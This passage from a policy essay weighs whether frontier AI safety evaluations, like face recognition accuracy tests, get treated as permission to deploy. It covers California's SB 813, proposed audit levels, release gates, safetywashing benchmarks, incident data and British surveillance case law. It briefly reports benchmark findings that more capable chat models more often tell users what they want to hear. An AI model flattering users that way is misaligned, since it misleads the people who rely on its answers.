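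SB 813 leaves more room for an outside standard. The chaptered text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the standard could come from the auditor instead of the developer. The developer may pay the auditor at market rates, provided that the fee doesn't depend on the findings. This removes the most direct incentive for bias, but a developer may still not rehire an auditor it considers too strict.

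An earlier draft would have given the state a larger role. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a commission that would publish minimum standards based on legal requirements and advanced standards reflecting best practice. The enacted law has the agency consult working groups on standards. These groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

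Other governments are considering similar schemes. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license verification organisations and require large developers to hire them, according to DLA Piper. Virginia has ordered a study of whether such a system is feasible.

### The four assurance levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (January 2026) proposed a more demanding kind of audit. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its stated policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practice. The last two standards partly address the worry about companies that promise too little, because a weak framework would look weak beside a competitor's. However, best practice would be a low standard if the whole industry were careless.

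The audits would cover the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. This would have been relevant to the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents were taking a test. Findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, so a company couldn't keep citing a report about an earlier model. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

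Not every audit would offer the same confidence. The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. The proposal recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information, with less reliance on the company's word and a broader view of its risks. The companies closest to the state of the art should reach it soon.
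- Level 3 takes fewer assumptions for granted again, but isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- Level 4 would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

The levels are a sensible response to limited access. An outside evaluator who had less than a week and only black-box access could no longer appear to offer the same assurance as one who had spent months with the company's records. Several contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but that is a poor reason to reject labelling audits by depth.

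A higher audit level gives more confidence in the findings and covers more of the company, but no level assesses whether a customer's use of the model is permissible. If a developer sold its model to the interior ministry with the list of protesters, Level 4 auditors could establish beyond serious doubt that the developer had described the contract honestly, secured the model and followed its policies, and still have nothing to report against the sale.

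Two parts of the proposal come close to addressing whether a government should use AI for a given purpose. One of its four risk categories is intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, and another is "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI. If a developer's acceptable-use policy counts as one of its safety policies, auditors could also usefully check whether the company enforces it. But the developer decides what counts as misuse under its policy, and a ministry that follows the policy isn't misusing anything. Brundage and colleagues also want particularly strong audit requirements for systems that governments buy for health or defence. Those requirements take account of how much is at stake in a use, but they don't address whether the government should be doing it.

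### The case for a release gate

A regulator could go further and decide whether a model may be released. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how governments might introduce such control in stages. Developers would first notify the government before a very large training run. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do, and eventually they might need approval for it, as is already required for rocket launches. The regulator would rely on tests by independent bodies when deciding on release. If these didn't show that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, it could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

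Belfield would enforce oversight through access to advanced chips. A developer that refused oversight couldn't accumulate enough of them to train a frontier model. The scheme depends on frontier models continuing to need huge amounts of computing power, and Belfield accepts that it would make much less sense if they didn't.

The obvious argument for a gate is that the company deciding whether to release a model earns the revenue if all goes well, while other people bear much of the harm if it doesn't. A regulator has no such financial interest in the release. A gate could also remove the advantage that a developer gets from a weak test, but only if the regulator required positive evidence of safety. The regulator would then treat a weak test as inconclusive, which would give the developer a reason to run a better one. If the regulator instead approved every model without proven dangers, it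 would formalize the present system, and developers would still benefit from weak tests.

However, the evaluations may not be good enough to carry so much legal weight, and the AI Security Institute has been wary of treating them as certification. Licensing based on unreliable tests would delay some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones, and the public might trust the approved models more than it does now. Few governments seem ready to license models, either. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment. It still recommends evaluating models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

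Requiring approval at release would also come too late to prevent harm done inside the company. Requiring it before training would be early enough, but the regulator would have to judge a model that didn't exist yet. Belfield notes that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, which is why he uses computing power as a rough proxy for danger.

The case for requiring models to pass an evaluation before release seems strongest for a few severe risks, such as biological weapons, where a mistaken release could be irreversible and a delay of some weeks would do comparatively little harm. It is weaker for general harms that a company can correct after launch.

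Even a well-run gate would establish only whether a model was safe enough to release. The interior ministry could then truthfully say that a regulator had approved its model. That would be more persuasive than Corsight's similar claim, which had only the National Physical Laboratory's test behind it, even though no one had looked at the watchlist. The state might also be both regulator and customer, which would leave it poorly placed to judge its own plans.

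### When a pass protects the developer

A test result can have legal force even when no approval depends on it. It may protect a developer from a regulator, or from someone who sues after being harmed.

Once European standards bodies have published a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, EU law will give a provider that follows it a presumption of conformity. Officials will have to assume that the provider meets the legal duties the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The Code of Practice gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but not that presumption.

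A bill in the Illinois General Assembly was more direct. It would have treated a developer with a suitable safety protocol as complying with one of its provisions if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU code's requirements or made a certain kind of agreement with a federal agency. Rules like this spare companies from doing the same work twice, but any gap in the European code would also have become a gap in Illinois law.

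California considered protecting developers of certified AI models from lawsuits. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that in 2025 the bill would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged their property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. The person suing would have needed evidence to rebut that presumption.

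In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person already has to prove carelessness. This change would have mattered most where evidence was scarce, and the developer holds most of the evidence about how it built and tested its model. Supporters of such a rule can argue that it gives companies a strong reason to seek voluntary certification, and that a private body could raise its standards faster than a legislature could. But developers might look for whichever certifier was easiest to satisfy. The bill let certifiers withdraw a certificate, but a certifier that depended on developers' fees might be reluctant to do so.

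The legislature dropped the presumption. Under the law it passed, an audit carried out to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. The wording refers to an audit that was performed, regardless of how well the developer did. An injured person could therefore cite an audit too, especially one that listed a weakness the developer hadn't fixed. The law also includes a disclaimer, much like NIST's, that it is not a state endorsement of any AI system.

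Developers have some protection from private lawsuits whether or not they pass an evaluation. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws expressly bar private parties from suing under them, which leaves enforcement to public officials. In California, only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalties, although employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

California's presumption would have applied to claims for personal injury or property damage. Being put on a watchlist is usually neither, so the decision to drop the presumption would not have helped a protester whom the interior ministry correctly identified.

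## Does the comparison hold? The argument premise by premise

Since the law doesn't turn a good evaluation result into permission, any permission has to come from what people infer from the result. The worry that they infer too much rests on an analogy with face recognition, which has four premises:

1. Police forces, suppliers and officials treated face recognition test results as grounds enough to deploy the technology.
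2. The results could serve that way because the tests took the purpose of the system as given.
3. Evaluations of frontier models also take purposes as given.
4. Similar pressures act on the people who use those evaluations.

If all four premises hold, there is a risk that evaluations of frontier models will be treated as permission to deploy them, without anyone examining what they will be used for. This is only a risk, so the conclusion can be true even if no particular release was a mistake. But even if every similarity between the two cases is real, the analogy can fail because a difference between them may matter more.

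### Bad results and the 2020 withdrawals

One objection to the first premise is that tests have also stopped deployments. Essex Police switched off its cameras after bad test results, and the most famous face recognition audit embarrassed the companies it named.

For that audit, *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They ran the photographs through software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. Each company's error rate was at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women.

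In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported a second round of tests from August 2018, which added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Darker-skinned women misclassified, original audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the audit improved a great deal, while Amazon and Kairos performed about as well as those three had at first. Amazon and Kairos have no earlier scores, so they may have improved too, but the pattern suggests that publicity explains much of the difference. In *Whose Risks Count?*, a study of AI incidents and company disclosures, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) cite the episode as evidence that publicizing failures can push companies to reduce them.

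The companies fixed the error and kept selling face recognition, which is roughly what we would expect from the first premise.

The withdrawals came later, in one week of June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition and that it opposed using the technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year, to give Congress time to write rules. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it.

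IBM's withdrawal was narrower than it sounded. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that the company had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a biometrics platform that would include face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft went further in 2022, announcing it would retire its tools for inferring a person's gender, age or emotional state from a face.

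Test scores don't explain these decisions well. Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling to US police within a day of each other, although Amazon's most recent error rate for darker-skinned women in the parliamentary test was 31.4 per cent and Microsoft's was 1.5 per cent. (Those rates are for guessing gender rather than matching faces, so they don't describe exactly what police were buying.) Microsoft retired its gender classifier even though it was close to perfect on the task in the *Saving Face* audit, so poor accuracy can hardly have been the reason. The audits had probably made the companies' products a public issue, and without them the protests might not have affected the companies. But the companies' stated reasons concerned who would use the software and under what rules.

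Meta's closure of Facebook's face recognition system in late 2021 also had little to do with accuracy. Allmendinger and colleagues count it among the changes that followed outside pressure. The same year, a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois.

The objection therefore shows that "grounds enough" is too strong a wording for the first premise. Virginia's law lists permitted purposes alongside its accuracy requirement, and Essex had an ethics committee and a legal assessment as well as test scores. However, pausing because of a bad score doesn't show that anyone examined the purpose. A force that switches its cameras off when the error rate is too high, and on again after a better test result, is basing both decisions on the score. The 2020 withdrawals were an exception, because better software would not have lifted Amazon's or Microsoft's ban.

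A weaker version of the premise still holds, and it is enough to support a warning about frontier models. Some police forces, suppliers and officials have cited test results as if they answered questions about purpose. A clear example is the police statement that a laboratory's findings helped to show face recognition was "legitimate" and "proportionate".

### Why a test's silence isn't a full explanation

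The problem with the second premise, a causal claim, is that nearly every test takes its purpose as given. Engineers measure a tyre's grip on a wet road without asking where the driver is going, and nobody treats the result as permission to drive there.

The difference may be that people don't usually dispute the purpose of a tyre. When they do dispute a purpose, an official who has to defend it needs something that looks neutral, and a test that takes no side is ideal. If the National Physical Laboratory's report on Corsight's software had covered whether police should scan crowds at all, the company would have found it much harder to call the report a defensible basis for deployment.

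Equality law also contributed. It led British police forces to look for bias figures, and would have done so however the testers had described their task. Once a force had the figures, it could easily use them for more than the law required. The overreach was possible because the test's purpose wasn't stated, but it wouldn't have happened without a demand for reassurance. The fourth premise, about pressures, is therefore more important than it first appears.

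### Purposes that threat models already forbid

The third premise looks false for dangerous-capability evaluations. A developer who tests whether a model helps novices build a biological weapon has already decided that building one is wrong. The threat model therefore includes a judgement about that purpose, and in this respect the evaluation does better than any face recognition test.

This is a good objection, and the premise has to change to meet it. A threat model lists a few purposes that almost everyone condemns, mostly those of people who would be misusing the model. It rarely includes the authorised customer who uses the model without stealing it or bypassing its safeguards, and whose aim is lawful but contested, such as an interior ministry that wants names for a watchlist of protesters.

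Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, provides a vocabulary for the gap. Working from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, she distinguishes six ways in which AI use leads to harm. Three are intentional:

- Harm by design, when the developer builds a system for a harmful task and the user wants the same thing. Her examples range from apps that create fake nude images to military targeting systems.
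- Misuse, when a user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions.
- Attacks on the AI system itself.

The unintentional types of harm are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, which arises when a system works as intended in a setting it doesn't suit. For instance, Amazon's search engine was working as intended, promoting popular and relevant products, when it ranked products that promoted vaccine misinformation above ones that debunked it.

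Under this scheme, misuse depends on what the developer intended. If the developer knowingly sells a model to the ministry for analysing posts, the ministry isn't misusing it. The case would fall somewhere between harm by design and integration harm. Hoffmann concedes that outsiders often can't tell those apart, because they would need to know how the companies made their decisions. Without evidence either way, she assumes the harm was unintentional.

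She doesn't treat harm by design as always wrong. Armies may lawfully use targeting systems against combatants, and she says the right response depends on whether society considers the intended harm acceptable or necessary. No capability test could determine whether society does. She also warns that performance standards can reduce AI failures without addressing other causes of harm.

Hoffmann's list of six mechanisms could directly improve frontier evaluation. She suggests it as a starting point for mapping the pathways by which models could cause severe harm, which developers are expected to do under the EU's Code of Practice. A developer who worked through the list would at least have to consider "harm by design", which the usual threat models barely cover.

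Developers can reply that they deal with contested customers through acceptable-use policies, and that nobody should expect a weapons test to do this too. That division of labour is fair if the policies work, but it does not justify treating the evaluation as if it had covered both weapons and contested customers.

The third premise holds as it stands for capability benchmarks, because a score on a coding or biology benchmark contains no information about who will use the model or why.

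### What 9,001 incidents can and can't show

Records of actual harm ought to help show whether threat models should be built around malicious users. That focus would be right if nearly all harm came from outsiders misusing AI systems, but too narrow if much of it came from customers using the systems as intended.

Allmendinger and colleagues gathered 9,001 incidents that three public databases recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, coded each incident from its record and the linked articles, and had to give a quotation for every label. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

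One of the labels addresses this question. The model had to state what purpose the provider gave for the system, then mark the harm as within that purpose, as misuse, or as unclear. The paper doesn't report totals for this label. Its main subject is whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that later occurred, which it studies using the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed reports with the US securities regulator both before and after the incident.

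The nearest published figure is for a risk category called "malicious actors and misuse", which covers 43 per cent of all 9,001 incidents. That appears to support the developers. Misuse is the largest single concern in the record, or close to it, and deserves serious attention in threat models.

But the category includes uses that aren't misuse in the sense meant here. It covers mass surveillance, whoever carries it out, so a government agency that used a surveillance product exactly as the supplier advertised would fall under "malicious actors". The share also depends heavily on which incidents one counts. It drops to 8 per cent among the 1,901, largely because many of the people who misuse AI, such as scammers, can't be matched to a listed company. Neither figure estimates how often misuse causes harm in the world.

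Even the missing totals wouldn't settle the question. Under the coding instructions, an incident is within purpose when the system was doing what it is evidently for, "including harm from its errors, bias or design". A wrongful arrest after a false match would therefore get the same label as the correct identification of a peaceful protester. The label doesn't distinguish the complaint that a system works badly from the complaint that it shouldn't be used for that job, and the two need to be kept separate.

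Someone could separate them with the same data, which the researchers have released. They would select the within-purpose incidents in the subcategory for disinformation and surveillance, then read them to see which involved an authorised customer and a working system. This wouldn't take long for the smaller sample, where the paper's results cover only 64 incidents in that subcategory. It would be the most direct test so far of whether threat models leave out a kind of harm that happens in practice.

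It would still be imperfect. The smaller sample excludes private companies, and OpenAI alone is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Police forces don't file with the securities regulator either, so their use of a system appears only if a listed company supplied or ran it. Incident databases also depend on journalists. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported incidents involving children, defines prevalence as frequency within its own collection rather than among children who use AI. The same caution applies even more to surveillance, which is less likely to make the news than a chatbot threatening a student, because people on a secret watchlist may never find out that a system identified them.

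The incident record therefore neither confirms nor refutes the third premise. The case for it rests on the contents of threat models, which support a narrower premise, that designers of frontier evaluations judge a few purposes unacceptable in advance and leave most of the disputed ones unexamined.

### Tests with and without a right answer

A face match has a right answer because two photographs either show the same person or don't, and whoever assembled the test usually knows which. The US government also holds millions of labelled photographs, and NIST keeps its test images private so vendors can't train their software on them.

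Many frontier evaluations lack the known correct answers that face recognition tests have. No one can look up whether a model gives a novice "meaningful help" with a weapon. Some tests have a clear outcome, such as whether an exploit runs, but someone must still judge what that shows about the model's general ability. Governments also have no stock of text or hard problems that would give them the advantage they have with faces.

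The problem appears to be widespread among ordinary benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Most of the benchmark papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. The review singles out alignment benchmarks, which often target qualities such as "harmlessness".

This difference could make frontier AI either more or less likely to repeat what happened with face recognition. It might be less likely to, because nobody can certify a result without an agreed standard. Virginia could write "98 per cent true positives" into a statute, but a legislature that wrote "no meaningful help to novices" would leave others to decide what the phrase meant. A vague finding also has less authority, since "the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk" is recognisably a company's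 opinion, whereas "99.95 per cent" sounds like an objective fact.

On the other hand, a result that depends on judgement is easier to manipulate. A developer under pressure can choose a more favourable proxy task or interpretation of the threshold without misreporting any numbers.

The second effect seems more important. Developers make their own release decisions, so without a certifiable standard they can still declare a model ready, with one less check on that judgment. If a deployment licence emerges for frontier models, it will probably be a paragraph in the developer's system card rather than a score required by law.

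### The pressures on those who use the results

The two fields clearly share some pressures. Suppliers want to sell, users want to get on with the job, and both have to reassure a public that can't check the claims for itself. AI developers also face the cost of training a model and the fear that a rival will release first. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra showed that developers can resist these pressures.

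One of Hoffmann's cases shows how people can give a score more authority than its maker claims for it. NarxCare gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its supplier says the score should inform decisions, not determine them. But many states require prescribers to consult the system, and in some of them law enforcement can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences follow the score, and patients in real pain have had trouble getting medicine.

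The tool rates patients, not AI systems, so the comparison is limited, but the same mechanism would apply. Disclaimers do little when everyone can see that going against the number is risky and following it is safe. When a model has a clean evaluation, a procurement officer who buys it can cite the evaluation if something goes wrong, while one who rejects it because its purpose seems doubtful has only an argument to support the decision.

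The securities filings show more directly which harms companies take seriously. US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues found that for half of the 1,901 incidents, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next report.

The other half was very uneven. Filings covered the risk types of 67 per cent of system failures, such as crashes and false outputs, but only 2 per cent of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power. This gap partly reflects how finely they sorted the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, coverage of social system harms rose from 2 to 42 per cent, still well below the 67 per cent for system failures.

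Discrimination and toxic content that demeaned whole groups went undisclosed in 85 per cent of incidents before 2024 and in 3 per cent since. For social system harms, the share barely changed, from 99 to 96 per cent. Similarly, face recognition companies learned to talk about bias while the purpose of their systems got little attention. Some of these samples are small (the 3 per cent is two incidents out of 62). The researchers think that the release of ChatGPT, rather than any single law or audit, started the general rise in disclosure.

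Their explanation for the gap is that harms appear in the filings when they hurt the company. A person who suffers discrimination can sue or complain, whereas surveillance of a whole population often leaves no one with a claim. Investor reports exist to protect investors, so it is unsurprising that they leave out other people's losses. But a developer has the same incentives when it decides whether to release a model. It is embarrassed if the model fails, but if the model works very well for a ministry with a bad purpose, the customer is satisfied and other people are harmed. Allmendinger and colleagues cite *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), an analysis of 499 reported incidents, for the finding that the people harmed are often not the system's users.

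The fourth premise holds, and may be too weak. British police who use a face recognition result have to comply with equality law and satisfy a data protection regulator and the courts, while a frontier developer mostly has to meet only its own standards.

However, the premise omits one difference. A police force deploys cameras for a particular purpose, whereas a developer releases a general-purpose model with thousands of possible uses and can't review each one when deciding whether to release it. The analogy predicts that a mistake will come later, when a customer with a specific purpose cites the release evaluation as if it had approved that purpose. There is little evidence for this step. Developers do cite evaluations to justify releasing their models, but none of the cases described so far involves an agency citing one to justify surveillance.

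### Poor measurement as the real fault

A critic could accept most of this but reject the diagnosis, arguing that AI evaluations mislead people because they measure badly. On this view, researchers know how to fix the problem with better measurement, and talk about purposes is a distraction.

Serious evidence supports the critic's starting point. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied safety benchmarks, on which a higher score is supposed to mean a safer model. They suspected that many of these benchmarks actually measured general ability. If so, a company could raise its safety scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety.

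The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models, as each model's capability score. They then checked how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean identical rankings, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

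| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
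| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with models' general ability about as strongly as scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college admission tests correlate with each other (81.5 per cent). The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. The more capable models were better at recognising moral norms but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

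The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the specific figures are out of date. A high correlation with ability also doesn't prove that a benchmark is useless, because more capable models might really be more truthful. Ren and colleagues object to counting that as a separate achievement in safety. Their criticism doesn't apply to dangerous-capability evaluations, which should track ability because they are meant to measure it.

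Developers' use of one version of BBQ supports the argument about licences better than it supports the critic. That version, which has unambiguous questions, correlated with capability at 76.8 per cent, and its creators had presented it as a check on reading comprehension, not as a measure of bias. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind and other developers reported it as a safety result anyway. Some suppliers have likewise disregarded NIST's disclaimers about endorsement.

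Bean and colleagues looked at a more general property, construct validity, which is whether a test measures the thing that people say it measures. They began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, narrowed them down by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts examine the 445 that remained. Some of what they found is basic:

- Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.
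- Just over half of the papers (53.4 per cent) offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.
- Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- About 38 per cent drew questions from human exams or other existing sources, which makes it more likely that a model has seen them in training.

Reusing a test designed for people to evaluate a model can mislead. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on it may still fail at the same problems with larger numbers.

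When two experts coded the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.52), and conference papers up to 2024 are a poor sample of the tests that developers now run before a release. But even if the review's percentages are off by a fair amount, the field clearly needs to improve.

Some of that work is under way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) builds on two old ideas from psychology. If several tests all measure mathematical reasoning, they should rank models similarly, and they should agree with each other more than with tests of something else. A researcher can check both from scores alone, and doing so would expose a mathematics benchmark that actually rewards reading skill.

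Incident records also give the critic some support. Hoffmann found AI failure to be the most prominent route to harm in the database she used, including at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty face recognition. In the securities study, system failures made up 796 of the 1,901 incidents, against 169 social system harms. Anyone who wants to reduce the number of recorded incidents should start with systems that don't work. (The bias of the records towards visible, newsworthy harm makes this comparison much less decisive than it looks.)

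However, the critic's diagnosis does not explain face recognition well. Matching faces is one of the best-measured tasks in AI, with clear answers, private test images and decades of practice. If poor measurement were the root of the problem, people should have overinterpreted these results less than others. Yet officials and suppliers used them to support claims about proportionality and legitimacy, which no error rate could support, however accurate.

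If researchers applied every recommendation in Bean and colleagues' review to the interior ministry's project, they would define the task precisely, perhaps as picking out the organisers of a protest from public posts. They would also sample the posts properly and report their uncertainty. The ministry would then know how well the model could do the job and be better placed to go ahead, but nobody would have considered whether the project was justified.

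The critic is right that a vague label makes it easier to treat a score as permission to use a model for a particular purpose. If a company says that a model passed its "safety" tests, a buyer can take that to mean that using the model is acceptable. The buyer would find it harder to infer approval of a watchlist if the company had to say that the model gives moral answers to multiple-choice questions, or that it scored below a stated level on a set of virology tasks. Precise definitions would therefore reduce the overreach, but they couldn't replace a judgement about the use.

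### The argument that survives

These objections narrow the argument that the analogy supports. People have sometimes used face recognition results to answer questions about purpose that the tests never addressed, though seldom as their only grounds. Because the tests left those questions open, people could read answers into the results, and the demand for reassurance gave them a reason to. Frontier evaluations rule out a few purposes but don't address most of the others that people dispute. The companies that interpret these evaluations have more freedom in doing so than a police force has with face recognition tests, and at least as much to gain.

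The third premise had to change most, and the change affects what anyone should ask of developers. Developers already consider purposes in their weapons and cyber evaluations, which begin from purposes they have condemned. The valid criticism is that they consider only crimes and catastrophes, when a paying customer with legal authority can also do serious harm.

The conclusion already describes how developers treat evaluations when they release models. Its claim about how customers will use those evaluations is still a prediction, which public documents could test. The analogy will have held if government agencies begin to cite developers' evaluations in their own impact assessments, as Essex Police cited NIST's. If agencies instead justify each use separately and mention the evaluations only as evidence about weapons and cyberattacks, this part of the worry will have been misplaced.

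## How surveillance law reviews the purpose of a deployment

A government agency that justifies each use of surveillance separately needs some way of deciding which uses are acceptable. Lawyers have worked on this problem for much longer than anyone has tested face recognition. For a live deployment, their method comes down to roughly five questions:

- Whom are the police looking for, and what gets a person onto the watchlist?
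- What do they intend to do when they find someone?
- Where will the cameras run, and for how long?
- What does the deployment cost everyone else who walks past?
- Would something less intrusive work nearly as well?

Accuracy figures help with estimating the cost and comparing methods, but not with deciding who belongs on the list.

### The legal test, applied at Holyhead

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a public authority that interferes with it must meet three conditions. The authority must act in accordance with the law, which means accessible rules limit its discretion and let people foresee roughly when it will act. It must pursue a legitimate aim, and the interference must be "necessary in a democratic society".

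Governments rarely fail the requirement to have a legitimate aim. The aims allowed under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights include public safety, the prevention of disorder or crime, and the economic well-being of the country. In *Berrehab v Netherlands* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that immigration control protected economic well-being.

Most of the argument is therefore about necessity. British courts split it into four questions, following the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling in *Bank Mellat*, a case about sanctions on an Iranian bank. They ask whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure helps to achieve that aim, whether a less intrusive measure could be used without unacceptably weakening the result, and whether the benefits outweigh the effects on people's rights. "Proportionality" can mean either the last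 question alone or all four.

The Home Office's trials at Holyhead, a Welsh ferry port with services to Ireland, are a useful example. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) allows the cameras to be used only at specified ports, and only to find people who are returning in breach of a deportation order or are wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) summarises the published records, which have 18 entries from November 2025 and February 2026. The cameras scanned 10,264 faces against watchlists of 1,942 to 6,535 people and produced two positive alerts.

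Enforcing deportation orders is a legitimate aim, and an important one when the person committed a serious crime. The cameras had some chance of helping, because travellers between Ireland and Britain face no routine passport checks and someone under a deportation order might well choose that route.

The less intrusive alternatives are harder to assess. Officers could compare ferry bookings with the list of deportation orders, which wouldn't require scanning anyone's face, but they would miss people travelling under another name. They could also question selected passengers. Most travellers would then be left alone, but questioning would be more unpleasant for the people selected, and officers might pick them by skin colour or accent. To show that the cameras were necessary, the Home Office would need to estimate how many people the other methods miss.

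The next step is to weigh the deployment's results against the number of people scanned. The cameras scanned about 5,000 other faces for each positive alert. For nearly all of those passengers, the system made a template, found no match and deleted the template. The records list four positive interventions but only two positive alerts, so it isn't clear how many of the interventions resulted from the cameras.

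The trials look defensible on these figures. Everyone on the list was already the subject of a deportation order or a warrant, and the cameras stood where such people might pass. But the trials produced only two alerts, and the same figures would be weak justification for a permanent camera or for a list of people who had done something less serious.

### What the British courts check

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, took South Wales Police to court over two deployments, one in a shopping street and one at a protest against the arms trade. He lost in the High Court in 2019 and won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

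The Court of Appeal found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. Watchlists could include people merely because the police wanted intelligence on them, and that could be almost anyone. The court also found that the force's data protection assessment was flawed and that the force had not checked properly for bias.

Bridges lost on proportionality, however. His lawyers argued that the court should consider the intrusion on everyone the cameras had scanned, not just on him. The judges replied that the effect on each person was negligible, and that a negligible effect doesn't count for more because other people experience it too. They held that weighing rights requires judgement rather than multiplying the effect by the number of people affected.

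That reasoning seems lopsided, because it adds up a deployment's benefits across everyone the police protect but not its harms across everyone the cameras scan. A court that compares one passer-by's trivial loss with the whole public's gain will rule for the police almost every time. The judges were right, though, that ten thousand trivial intrusions don't make a grave one. The more serious collective harm is probably that some people stay away from a march, and counting scans wouldn't show how many.

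A police force could fix the faults the court found in the rules by writing down who may go on its watchlists and where it may put its cameras, even if it still scanned as many people as before.

On 21 April 2026, the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife campaigner whom the force's system had wrongly identified, brought the case with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. According to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*, they argued that the policy was so permissive that the force's use of the cameras wasn't "in accordance with law". The court held that the policy's deployment criteria were clear enough to stop officers acting on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection".

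The judges accepted that the policy dealt with the risk of deterring people from public life. They said a discrimination challenge might succeed if it were properly evidenced, but that the claimants' lawyers had only "faintly asserted" one.

Thompson said after the ruling that he planned to appeal. Carlo said the appeal would aim to restrict live face recognition to the most serious cases. The judges would then be asked to consider the purposes of deployments as well as the clarity of the rules.

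Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, went well beyond the ruling when he said that the question was no longer whether the police should use the technology but "why we would choose not to". His remark suggests that people can mistake a court ruling, like a test result, for general permission to use a technology. A finding that a policy adequately limits police discretion doesn't show that each deployment is worthwhile, and neither does a low error rate.

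The claimants lost, but Carlo said the case had already led the force to change its policy and pay Thompson compensation.

### The EU's list of permitted purposes

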